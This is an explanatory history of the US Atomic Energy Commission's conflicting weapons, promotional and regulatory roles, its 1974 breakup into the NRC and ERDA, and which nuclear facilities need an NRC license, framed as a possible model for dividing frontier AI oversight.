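# The 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission, and whether frontier AI oversight should be divided the same way

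## The Atomic Energy Commission and its three jobs

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1947 to January 1975. It produced the explosive material for the country's bombs and had the bombs built. It also tried to create a private nuclear power industry, and from 1954 it set and enforced that industry's safety rules. Congress broke up the agency in 1974. By then, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts in its *History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should promote and regulate the industry. Congress created the NRC as the civilian regulator and moved both the weapons work and the promotional work to a second new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA).

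### Bomb material and reactor fuel

A nuclear explosive needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and give off enough new neutrons to keep the reaction going. In practice, the main ones are enriched uranium and plutonium.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the lighter form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most American power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent, while a weapon typically uses uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The same process produces both, so a country or company that can make reactor fuel has most of what it needs to make bomb material.

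Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors produce it. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over several days. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. The AEC had reactors solely to produce plutonium for weapons, but ordinary power reactors also produce some as a by-product. This physical process links the civilian and military sides of the technology, however the government divides responsibility for them.

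The legal name for these materials is special nuclear material, which the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defined as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material the AEC added with the President's written approval. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and guarding that protect this material from theft or diversion into weapons. A license is a regulator's permission to do something otherwise illegal, under conditions the regulator can enforce.

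### The monopoly of 1946

The Army's wartime Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, and after the war Congress had to decide who would take over its plants and secrets. One early bill would have given wide powers to an administrator and a deputy. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes two objections to it: the President could in some circumstances have filled those posts with military officers, and the bill mentioned peaceful uses of atomic energy only vaguely. Its opponents included scientists and workers at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, where much of the wartime research was done.

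Congress chose civilian control instead. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a commission of five members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent and who could hold no other employment. The armed forces kept a role in the agency. One of their members had to head its Division of Military Application, and a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives had a right to full information on anything it judged militarily relevant. If the committee thought an AEC decision would harm the forces, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the President for a final ruling.

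The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country (the 1946 term for what was later called special nuclear material), whoever had made it, and every plant that could produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. It could distribute small amounts for research and medicine, but never enough for a weapon. Congress also created a category of secret information called restricted data, which covered the making of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty. The AEC could not even exchange information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

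The law allowed licenses for nonmilitary uses. But outside a narrow allowance for research, it barred them for any activity that produced fissionable material, even as a byproduct. Since a reactor running on uranium inevitably makes plutonium, that restriction alone was enough to keep private companies out of nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls the result a virtual government monopoly of the technology.

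### The reversal of 1954

Eight years later Congress opened the field to private industry. Walker and Wellock, who were historians on the NRC's staff, attribute the change mostly to Cold War rivalry. Officials saw no urgent need for the electricity, but they feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first and win prestige and allies by it. AEC Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". That December, President Eisenhower warned the United Nations about nuclear war and promised that atomic energy would also have peaceful benefits.

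The 1954 Act let private companies own and run reactors under an AEC license and gave them access to much of the technical information they had lacked. The government still owned all special nuclear material, including the fuel in private reactors, and in effect lent it to the companies.

The Act also gave the AEC competing instructions. One of its stated purposes was a program "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" for peaceful ends, but only as far as was consistent with national defense and with public health and safety. Congress left the AEC to balance promotion against protection. For research and development licenses, including those for reactors meant to show that a design could be commercially useful, Congress told the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation that would let it meet its obligations.

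### What the three jobs involved

**Weapons and material.** This was the AEC's original work, and Congress ranked it first by making the common defense and security the "paramount objective" in both Acts. The President decided at least once a year how much fissionable material the AEC should produce. The AEC could produce weapons only with his express consent, which he also had to give at least once a year. He could then direct it to deliver finished weapons to the armed forces.

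The AEC owned the plants and laboratories for this work but relied heavily on contractors to run them. The University of California, for instance, operated the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. A contractor producing material in an AEC plant had to report to the agency, admit its inspectors, obey its safety and security rules and get its permission before subcontracting. The AEC imposed these requirements by contract rather than by licensing its plants, and it also wanted the material the plants produced.

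**Promotion.** In January 1955 the AEC announced a "power demonstration reactor program". It offered to do reactor research in its national laboratories, pay companies fixed sums for their own research, and waive for seven years the charge for using government-owned fuel. Utilities and equipment makers were to supply the capital for the plants and pay the other operating costs. No reactor design had yet proved best, and the AEC wanted companies to try several.

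The industry was interested but wary. Nuclear plants would cost far more to build and run than plants burning coal or oil, and quick profits were unlikely. A General Electric manager also told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible no matter how careful everyone was. By August 1955, five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build, two of them without government help. According to Walker and Wellock, the announcements pleased and somewhat surprised the AEC.

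**Regulation.** The AEC set up a regulatory staff soon after the 1954 Act passed. The staff wrote standards for radiation protection, for the distribution and safeguarding of nuclear material, and for the qualifications of reactor operators. It also reviewed applications for private reactors in two steps. A company first submitted a safety analysis of its proposed plant and site, and the AEC issued a construction permit if it found the analysis acceptable. Once the plant was complete, and the AEC found that it met the safety requirements, the company received a license to load fuel and operate. A commercial license ran for up to forty years. The AEC could not issue one to a company under foreign control, or to anyone if it thought doing so would endanger national defense or public health and safety.

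A panel of part-time outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, examined each application separately from the staff. ("Safeguards" here means safety features, not what it meant above.) The commissioners received advice from both and decided each case.

The first step did not require a finished design. An applicant had only to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would pose no undue risk, and construction could go ahead while safety questions remained open. AEC officials knew that people could reasonably dispute this approach, but they saw no alternative, because the government had committed itself to rapid development and nobody had much experience running power reactors. It was uncertain, for example, how steel would hold up under years of radiation. The advisory committee's chairman, C. Rogers McCullough, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was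 acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

The AEC exercised that judgment while it was also trying to recruit the applicants. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation", and Walker and Wellock report that his view was common among AEC officials. Promoters of nuclear power also had a reason to care about safety, since they understood that one bad accident could set the industry back for years. Still, Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC put its military and promotional duties first and gradually lost the public's trust on safety as a result. They wrote for the regulator that the breakup created, so a reader might discount their verdict a little. Libby's remark is harder to discount because he made it as a serving commissioner in the program's first years.

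### Commissioners, managers and the Joint Committee

The same five commissioners oversaw all three jobs. They served five-year terms, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He chose the chairman, who spoke for the agency and presided at its meetings but had one vote like the others. A utility that took an AEC subsidy to build a demonstration reactor would then apply to the same commissioners for its construction permit and operating license.

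A General Manager handled the executive work under the commissioners. Under the 1946 Act, the President appointed the manager with the Senate's consent. In 1954 Congress gave that power to the commissioners, who could also dismiss the manager at will. The 1954 Act also provided for an Inspection Division to find out whether the AEC's contractors, licensees and employees were obeying the law and the agency's rules. The commissioners appointed its director as well.

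Outside scrutiny came mainly from Congress, through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The 1946 Act created the committee, which had eighteen members, nine from each chamber. Power Magazine, a trade publication, calls its creation a major mistake because it blurred the line between legislative and executive authority. The committee did have an unusual role in administration. Before the AEC could add a substance to the list of special nuclear materials, for example, it had to submit the decision to the committee and wait thirty days, unless the committee waived the delay.

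The committee pressed the AEC on safety at times, but in the 1950s its Democratic majority complained mainly that the AEC was developing nuclear power too slowly. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, wanted private firms to build the plants. In 1956 two members of the committee, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, introduced a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants itself, each of a different design. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, but it put the AEC under strong pressure to show results. A Joint Committee on Atomic Energy print lists Holifield as still serving in the 93rd Congress (1973 and 1974), as chairman of the committee's Subcommittee on Licensing and Regulation. The AEC's overseers therefore combined promotion with regulation much as the AEC did.

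### The successor agencies

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The NRC and ERDA opened on January 19, 1975, and ERDA and two other agencies merged into the new Department of Energy (DOE) on October 1, 1977, according to *Atomic Fission*, an account of the breakup by NRC and DOE historians (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). Since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, has run the weapons program.

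| Job | Until January 1975 | January 1975 to September 1977 | Since October 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and their material | AEC | ERDA | DOE (through NNSA since 2000) |
| Nuclear power research and promotion | AEC | ERDA | DOE |
| Licensing of civilian nuclear power | AEC | NRC | NRC |

The NRC (2014) credits this separation of regulator from promoter with making oversight of the nuclear industry credible. That claim is the main reason people cite the breakup in arguments about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Like nuclear technology, these models have commercial and military uses, and the federal government wants them to advance quickly but worries about the harm they could do. The AEC was responsible for all of these interests, and its breakup is an example of how to divide them.

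## Why Congress broke up the commission in 1974

The case against the AEC began to build in 1956, when the agency approved a reactor that its own safety advisers doubted. Congress abolished the agency eighteen years later, during an energy crisis, in a bill mostly about energy research. The safety complaints explain why the regulators got their own agency, but not why Congress acted when it did, and they had little to do with where the weapons program went.

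### The Fermi 1 permit

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, asked the AEC for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, on Lake Erie. Detroit and Toledo were both within 30 miles. The plant, Fermi 1, was to be a fast breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it consumes. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with the water-cooled designs in earlier applications.

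The AEC had strong reasons to want this plant. It was the first to come up for a permit under the power demonstration program, which had made a modest start. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the program's first round drew four proposals, none of which kept strictly to the AEC's selection criteria.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside experts, told the commissioners in an internal report that it lacked the information to say the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard". It also doubted that the company could answer the open questions on its proposed schedule and urged the AEC to do more experiments with breeder reactors.

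All this came out by accident during budget hearings in June 1956. Clarence Cannon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, suggested to AEC Chairman Lewis Strauss that the company had no intention of building its reactor in the foreseeable future. Strauss answered that the company had spent $8 million and would break ground on August 8, and that he planned to attend, although the AEC was still deciding whether to grant the permit. The next day, Commissioner Thomas Murray disclosed what the advisory committee had concluded while he was arguing for more research money.

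The law required the AEC to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". When the committee asked for the report, the AEC offered a copy on condition that the committee keep it confidential, and the committee refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for the report, but the AEC turned him down, saying the document was internal.

The AEC's regulatory staff was more hopeful than the advisers because the company had agreed to run tests on the points the advisers had raised. On August 2, six days before the groundbreaking, the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to show that the company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit until it was satisfied on safety, but he said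 that waiting "might delay a very important program".

The AEC's role in promoting nuclear power could affect this decision without anyone falsifying the engineering. Walker and Wellock's explanation is that safety was a matter of judgment, with few hard numbers to settle it, while a reactor under construction was a visible result the AEC could show to Congress. Officials found it easier to assume that science would answer the safety questions than that companies would build reactors.

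The permit alone endangered no one, since the plant could not run without a second license, but the second decision would have been harder to make freely than the first. By then the company would have put a great deal of money into the plant, relying on the AEC's approval, and to refuse the license the commissioners would have had to stop a project they had publicly championed. The secrecy is harder to defend than the permit, because Michigan and the Joint Committee needed to know the advisers' doubts to judge the permit for themselves.

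Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, had his staff study whether separate agencies should promote and regulate atomic energy. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. Anderson settled for three changes to licensing: the advisory committee would be established by statute, the AEC would have to publish the committee's reports on license applications, and every reactor application would get a public hearing.

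The AEC opposed all three reforms, which were Congress's first to reactor licensing. It accepted them because Anderson attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act of August 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, which was too little for a serious accident. The bill added $500 million of government cover, a subsidy without which companies had threatened to stop work.

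### Separate staffs under the same five commissioners

The AEC later separated its regulators from its developers while keeping both in the agency. A Director of Regulation took charge of rule-writing, licensing and inspection. By 1968, when the law professor Harold Green published a critique of the AEC's licensing, the regulatory staff had no organizational connection to the research staff. Boards drawn from outside the AEC's workforce heard individual cases.

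In *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, Gross (1976) surveys the legal commentary and reports that critics acknowledged all of this but were still unhappy. The five commissioners still made the final decisions on both promotion and regulation, and they had many ties to the scientists and companies whose work they judged.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) also reported, in *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, that development was so much larger than regulation that it took up the commissioners' time, and they needed a Director of Regulation to handle safety from day to day. The separation meant to protect regulation therefore also made it easier for the commissioners to leave regulation to someone else.

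The committee called the regulatory side "weak and undernourished", and its figures support that description. In fiscal year 1969 the AEC had $239 million for developing and regulating civilian reactors, and less than 4 percent of it ($9 million) went to regulation. By 1974 the share had risen to 14 percent, or $54 million. The regulators had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the whole agency's technical facilities were worth $9.7 billion.

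Meanwhile, the commission's regulators had far more work. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times the size of any then running. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload grew by about 600 percent. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than eighteen months. The industry complained bitterly, and one utility executive compared licensing to the Spanish Inquisition.

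Citizen groups complained of the opposite. Federal law let anyone whose interests a plant might affect join the licensing hearing as a full party, with the right to offer evidence and cross-examine witnesses. More and more people did so because they thought the AEC was not doing its job. Many came to see the hearing as a "stacked deck", in Gross's words, because by the time it opened, the AEC's staff had worked on the application with the company for about a year and had usually concluded, at least informally, that the plant should go ahead.

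The AEC rarely refused a license. This could have meant that its regulators were lenient, or that its staff made companies fix weak plans before the hearing. Citizens who joined the process at the hearing had no good way to tell which, and the AEC's other job, promoting nuclear power, gave them reason to suspect leniency.

### The core cooling rule

The most damaging dispute concerned what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water. Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, because the radioactive products in it are still decaying. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, that heat could melt the fuel unless an emergency system quickly pumped in more water.

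Early reactors were small, and engineers trusted the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold whatever a melted core released. Newer plants produced more decay heat, but manufacturers did not enlarge the buildings in proportion. In October 1967 an AEC task force reported that a meltdown was improbable but that, if the emergency cooling failed, a melted core could break through the containment. The public's safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that hardly anyone had tested.

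The AEC had been planning an experimental reactor to test them since the early 1960s. The project ran chronically late, partly because of weak management and design changes. Money was also short. The AEC moved funds from this project and other safety research on existing reactors to developing the breeder reactor, over the protests of its regulatory staff and its advisory committee. Promotion thus affected regulation without interfering in any licensing decision, because the regulators relied on research managed and paid for by the development side of the agency, which had other priorities.

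In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's Idaho test site ran preliminary experiments. They heated a small mock core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break without reaching the core.

The mock core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the apparatus differed from a real plant in other ways, so the experiments did not show that real cooling systems would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the AEC's methods for predicting how real systems would behave.

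The news came at a bad time for the agency. Utilities short of power wanted faster licensing, opponents were contesting several proposed plants, and AEC Chairman Glenn Seaborg was persuading President Nixon to back the breeder reactor. Walker and Wellock report that the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them even from the Joint Committee. It then approved "interim acceptance criteria" for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem. Harold Price, the Director of Regulation, presented the criteria to the press on June 19, 1971.

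The criteria in effect capped the heat a reactor could generate, so some utilities would have to run their plants at lower power. Even so, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded two years earlier, called them "operationally vague and meaningless", and others wanted the eleven plants then operating shut down. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had some of the same reservations but were not alarmed.

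The AEC decided to hold public hearings on the rule, hoping to settle the technical issues so that they would not delay one plant after another. But members of its own staff and experts from its laboratories used the hearings to dispute the rule. The AEC answered outside critics by saying that they exaggerated, but it could not easily say that about the people who ran its experiments.

Walker and Wellock think the regulatory staff took the Idaho results seriously, and that the agency hurt itself mainly by acting in haste when it should have admitted the uncertainty. That seems right, and it also shows how much the job of promoting nuclear power harmed the AEC. An agency that only regulated might have written the same rule, but it would have had much less reason to hide the experiments that prompted it.

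On July 23, 1971, about a month after Price's announcement, the AEC lost a federal appeals court case over the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their major decisions. The AEC's rules let its hearing boards ignore environmental questions that no party had raised, and the court held that the agency had to consider them on its own initiative.

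The ruling affected the AEC's own projects as well as its licensing, so the agency had to file an environmental impact statement before starting work on its breeder project. *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck, 1982) reports that the AEC had not finalized its 4,500-page draft when it closed and left the statement to ERDA.

### How an energy bill came to abolish the AEC

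In his first reorganization plan, in March 1971, President Nixon asked Congress to merge several departments into new ones, including a Department of Natural Resources that would coordinate policy on oil, coal, water and minerals. This department would have controlled the policy and funding of the AEC's research, but the AEC would have kept its identity and operations. The bill died in committee.

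On June 29, 1973, Nixon tried again with a plan centered on energy. He proposed creating a department of energy and natural resources and replacing the AEC with two agencies. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) would take over the AEC's laboratories and plants, along with research on coal and other fuels then done elsewhere in the government. A five-member Nuclear Energy Commission would take over the AEC's licensing.

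The Senate committee attributed the change from 1971 to the growing importance of energy research and the wish to make the best use of the AEC's existing facilities. The AEC had the largest concentration of scientists and engineers in the federal government, so converting it was the obvious way to get a general energy laboratory quickly.

The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. On November 7 Nixon said on television that the country needed a unified effort to become self-sufficient in energy. He asked Congress to consider ERDA and the new nuclear commission separately from the larger department, which was controversial and would slow them down. Two bills followed at the administration's request. Representative Chet Holifield was the main sponsor of H.R. 11510 in the House. S. 2744 went to a Senate subcommittee under Senator Abraham Ribicoff.

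Even then Congress took most of a year. Buck blames the delay on the Watergate scandal and many disputes among congressional committees over the size and shape of the new agencies. Ribicoff's committee held seven days of hearings between December 1973 and March 1974. The administration's witnesses all wanted Congress to act quickly. Environmental groups were more worried that ERDA would favor nuclear power over other energy sources, and they wanted a strong regulator to check it.

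They had a point about ERDA, since nearly 99 percent of its roughly 92,000 workers, counting contractors, would come from the AEC. The committee responded by adding a provision that no energy technology should get an "unwarranted priority". It also guaranteed each of ERDA's nondefense programs at least 7 percent of the civilian research money unless Congress adopted a separate policy for nonnuclear research. It approved the amended bill 10 to 0 on May 29, 1974.

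### What the Senate did to the regulator

The administration had put little thought into the regulatory half of its bill. As introduced, the bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept the sitting commissioners without a new Senate vote, and left the regulatory division as it was. Ribicoff's committee rewrote almost all of that half, and much of its work stayed in the final Act.

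| Subject | Administration bill | Senate committee, June 1974 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's name | Nuclear Energy Commission | Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Top staff | One Director of Regulation | Three equal directors, with nobody between them and the commissioners | Three directors, plus an executive director who cannot stop them from going to the commissioners |
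| Safety research | ERDA staff or outside contractors | The regulator's own research office | The regulator's own research office |
| Notice to the public of significant safety incidents | None | Within 5 days | Within 15 days |
| Technical studies for citizen groups | None | On good-faith request | None |

Several of these changes responded to specific failures of the AEC. The committee wanted a research office because it believed regulation would not be fully separate from development while the regulator depended on ERDA's people for its evidence. The delays to the cooling tests had shown the risk of this dependence. The duty to publish incidents promptly would have made it harder to hold back bad news. The committee also gave the protection of nuclear material an office equal in rank to the one for reactor safety.

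The committee expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from $54.4 million in fiscal year 1974 to $125.4 million the next year. About $53 million of the new total was for safety research, which the development side of the AEC had managed until then. Much of the apparent growth was therefore money transferred from the development side. The regulator still gained from the transfer, because it could now decide which experiments to run.

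The House and Senate passed different versions, and a conference committee reconciled them on October 8, 1974. According to the House of Representatives' conference report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the title of the House bill still called the regulator the Nuclear Energy Commission. The conferees substituted their own text for the Senate's. They compromised on the staff structure by including an executive director, which the Senate had not wanted, and giving the three directors direct access, which it had wanted. They rejected the Senate's position on help for citizen groups.

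The conferees also overlooked an error. One section of Congress's *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) requires an audit of the "Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission", an agency that never existed.

In its declaration of purpose, Congress found it "in the public interest that the licensing and related regulatory functions" of the AEC "be separated from the performance of the other functions of the Commission". Congress wanted the separation to be orderly and to leave each side with adequate technical and other resources. A later section says that the NRC's funding should reflect the need for effective regulation in relation to the growth of the nuclear industry. Given the AEC's record on budgets, this was a sensible provision, though it did not bind a later Congress to provide the money.

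Ford signed the bill three days after the conference report. The White House file *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) contains the papers sent to him, including recommendations from the agencies concerned. The AEC recommended that he approve the bill, which would abolish the commission.

### Safety reform or energy reorganization?

There are two accounts of why Congress broke up the AEC. In one, Congress was responding to the agency's failure as a safety regulator. Gross takes this for granted and sets out to examine "the criticism which motivated the AEC's abolition". In the other, Congress was building an energy research agency out of the AEC's laboratories, and the regulator was what remained. Buck, who wrote for DOE, says Congress created ERDA in response to the country's growing need for energy, and she barely mentions the regulator.

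Much of the evidence favors the energy account. The declaration of purpose opens with the need to develop all energy sources, and public health and safety come last in its list of aims. The budget office told Ford that separating promotion from regulation was the second of the bill's three major purposes, though it did call this "a reform long sought by many groups". ERDA would start with about $4.2 billion and 7,100 federal employees, and the NRC with about $140 million and 1,900 employees. The administration's draft created the regulator by renaming the AEC and removing everything except its commissioners and licensing staff.

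The Joint Committee's staff had considered separate agencies in the 1950s. Critics had argued for them on safety grounds for years, but Congress did not act until it also wanted something from the AEC's laboratories.

But energy research alone does not explain the breakup. ERDA could have studied coal and solar power while keeping the licensing staff separate within the agency, as the AEC had. Licensing may have been better suited to a commission that hears cases than to a research agency under a single administrator, which could explain the administration's draft. It does not explain why the Senate gave the regulator its own research office, required new confirmations for the sitting commissioners, or wanted the regulator to do studies for the citizen groups fighting its licenses. The committee said explicitly that it was responding to growing criticism of a "basic conflict" between the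 AEC's jobs.

The most plausible reading is that the oil shortage got the bill moving and set its overall shape, while two decades of complaints about the AEC determined how strong and how separate the regulator would be. The record of Fermi 1 and the cooling tests was enough to persuade a Senate committee unanimously once it had a bill to consider, but there is little sign that the record could have produced the bill.

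### Why the weapons stayed with research

None of the complaints about reactor licensing concerned where the weapons program should go, though it was the largest program ERDA inherited. The Senate committee expected ERDA to have roughly $4.2 billion in its first fiscal year. More than $1.5 billion of that was for military development and production, slightly more than for all the civilian energy programs that came from the AEC.

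The weapons went to ERDA mostly because the rest of the AEC's property did. Nixon's 1973 plan made the whole agency, apart from licensing, the core of ERDA, and Congress followed it. The Act gave ERDA every AEC function that Congress did not specifically assign elsewhere, so leaving the weapons with the laboratories required no separate decision. Removing them would have meant dividing a network of government plants and laboratories with some 85,000 contract employees, where weapons and energy research often took place at the same site.

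The 1974 Act also followed the 1946 pattern on civilian control. ERDA's administrator had to come from civilian life, and nobody could take the post within two years of leaving active duty as a regular officer. The Senate committee had wanted five years. An active general or admiral, serving under the administrator, directed the Division of Military Application.

Still, Congress remained open to moving the military functions out of ERDA. Section 307 of the Act required ERDA's administrator, in his first year, to review with the Secretary of Defense whether to transfer them to the Defense Department or another agency. The review covered weapons development, the control of secret nuclear data, naval reactors, nuclear power for spacecraft and the production of special nuclear material.

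The first administrator, Robert Seamans, an engineer and former Secretary of the Air Force, reported in January 1976 that the weapons program should stay in the agency. He thought splitting its management and funding between agencies would weaken it. The weapons laboratories were also unusually good at non-nuclear energy research, which was another reason to keep them. He proposed giving the weapons program a budget separate from the energy programs and having the assistant administrator for national security make sure it got priority in the laboratories and production plants.

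Seamans was judging whether his own agency should lose more than a third of its money, which is a reason for caution about his answer. But as a former head of the Air Force, he had no obvious prejudice against the Defense Department, and anyone could check that the laboratories did both weapons and energy work. His remedy shows that sharing the laboratories had a drawback, however. If weapons work had priority, energy research, which Congress had created ERDA to do, would have to wait whenever the two competed for the same people or equipment.

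ERDA also inherited the AEC's authority over safety at the weapons plants. The NRC could license only a few kinds of ERDA facility, not the plants that made bombs or the material for them.

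## Which nuclear facilities need an NRC license

When Congress created the NRC, it kept most of the exemptions that had covered the AEC's own plants and contractors, but listed a few government facilities that would need a license. Whether a facility needs a license therefore depends mainly on who runs it and for what purpose, and much less on how dangerous it is. A large reactor that makes plutonium for bombs can run without an NRC license, while a small university reactor needs one.

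### The legal test

Under section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who builds or runs a "production facility" or a "utilization facility" generally needs a license. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, defines both terms. A production facility is equipment that can make special nuclear material in amounts significant for national defense, or in a way that could affect public health and safety. A utilization facility is equipment that can use such material on that scale. Reactors qualify, but Congress expressly excluded atomic weapons.

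Four questions then settle most cases:

1. Is the operator a "person"? Section 11s defines the word to include individuals, companies, states, foreign governments and every federal agency "other than the Commission". The Commission was the AEC, and its successors inherited the exception. NRC regulations accordingly leave out DOE, except where section 202 applies.
2. Is the operator working for DOE? Contractors run most of DOE's plants, and they are persons. Section 110a exempts them when they process special nuclear material, or build or operate a facility, "under contract with and for the account of" the Commission, which here means DOE.
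3. Is it a military reactor? Under section 91b, the President can direct DOE to authorize the Defense Department to make or acquire a reactor "for military purposes". Section 110b, in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2140*, then frees the department and its contractors from needing a license for it.
4. Is it one of the DOE facilities in section 202 of the 1974 Act? These need a license even though DOE is not a person and section 110a would otherwise exempt its contractors. Congress left the military exemption in section 110b alone.

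Section 202 now has five entries in the U.S. Code:

- Demonstration breeder reactors cooled by liquid metal, if they run as part of a utility's generating system or serve to demonstrate that the design is suitable for commercial use.
- Other demonstration reactors that operate in either of those ways, except reactors that already existed when the Act took effect.
- Facilities mainly for receiving and storing high-level radioactive waste from licensed activities.
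- Facilities for the long-term storage of DOE's own high-level waste, unless they are part of research and development.
- Plants that make mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, for DOE but for use in a licensed commercial reactor. Research and test facilities are again an exception.

Most of these facilities serve the commercial power industry in some way. Only the storage of DOE's own waste is a purely governmental activity. In 1978 Congress told the NRC to study whether to extend its authority to more of the government's waste sites, but Congress has added only one entry to the list since 1974, the mixed-oxide plants in 1998.

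### Five facilities

A utility company counts as a person and runs its reactor on its own behalf, so it needs a license. In 2025 the NRC regulated 94 commercial power reactors and 29 research and test reactors, according to *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025), a brief for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company, also needs a license even though the federal government owns it, because the definition of a person covers government corporations.

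A DOE plutonium production reactor does not need an NRC license. DOE is not a "person" under the licensing requirement, section 110a exempts the contractor who runs the reactor, and section 202 does not mention production reactors. DOE therefore sets and enforces the safety rules itself. The armed forces could not take over plutonium production under section 91b, because Congress barred the Defense Department from making special nuclear material except as an incidental result of running a reactor.

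DOE does need a license for one kind of facility, a high-level waste repository. To get it, the cabinet department must persuade the independent NRC that its plans are safe. Section 202 covers both waste from licensed power plants and DOE's own waste, much of which comes from making weapons. DOE applied to the NRC for permission to build a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has never opened.

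The mixed-oxide plant was part of a plan to get rid of surplus weapons plutonium by turning it into fuel for commercial reactors. A contractor building such a plant for DOE would normally have been exempt from NRC licensing, so Congress added the plant to the section 202 list. Congress also had to lift a restriction on spending money to have the NRC license DOE's defense facilities. DOE abandoned the plant before finishing it and chose the same building for making the plutonium cores of new warheads. That work requires no NRC license, and its product would not go to a licensed reactor.

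The last case is a microreactor, a very small power reactor, planned for Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. It would produce about 5 megawatts for the base, which now relies on the Alaska grid and its own diesel generators. The Air Force could probably have sought a military exemption, but it decided to seek an NRC license. Ponangi and Haemer (2026), also writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, could not find a public explanation for that decision. They point to a 2018 statute that called for a pilot project with a "licensed" microreactor, and to the Air Force's requirement that a private developer own the plant and sell power to the base. They expect the NRC to treat the plant as a commercial reactor because its main purpose is to supply electricity.

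Military reactors also differ in whether they need an NRC license. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute runs a reactor under an NRC license, while the Fast Burst Reactor at White Sands Missile Range operates under an Army permit.

### Tritium from a licensed reactor

This test also allows some weapons work in licensed civilian reactors. TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee makes tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the explosive power of warheads. Half of any supply decays in about twelve years, so DOE has to keep replacing it. Congress legislated for a tritium production program in 1996, according to the notes to the U.S. Code.

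TVA puts rods containing lithium into the reactor at Watts Bar, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. DOE later extracts the tritium at one of its own sites. The reactor also generates electricity for TVA's customers, so TVA needs an NRC license for it, as it does for any other power reactor. The NRC had to decide whether the plant could hold the rods safely. The President, Congress and DOE decide whether the country needs the tritium.

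Section 57e of the Atomic Energy Act forbids using special nuclear material from licensed reactors in nuclear explosives. The ban does not cover tritium, which is not special nuclear material. The law classes tritium from a reactor as byproduct material.

The distinction has a reasonable technical basis, since nobody can make a nuclear bomb out of tritium alone. Even so, a commercial power plant now supplies an ingredient for the country's warheads. This arrangement weakens the separation of civilian and military work, but it puts one step of weapons production under an independent safety regulator, which DOE's own production reactors never had.

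### New reactors under DOE's approval

DOE has long run research reactors without NRC licenses, including the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. These served the government's own programs. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14301, which directed DOE to quickly approve private companies' test reactors, including at least three outside the national laboratories. The goal was for each of those to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

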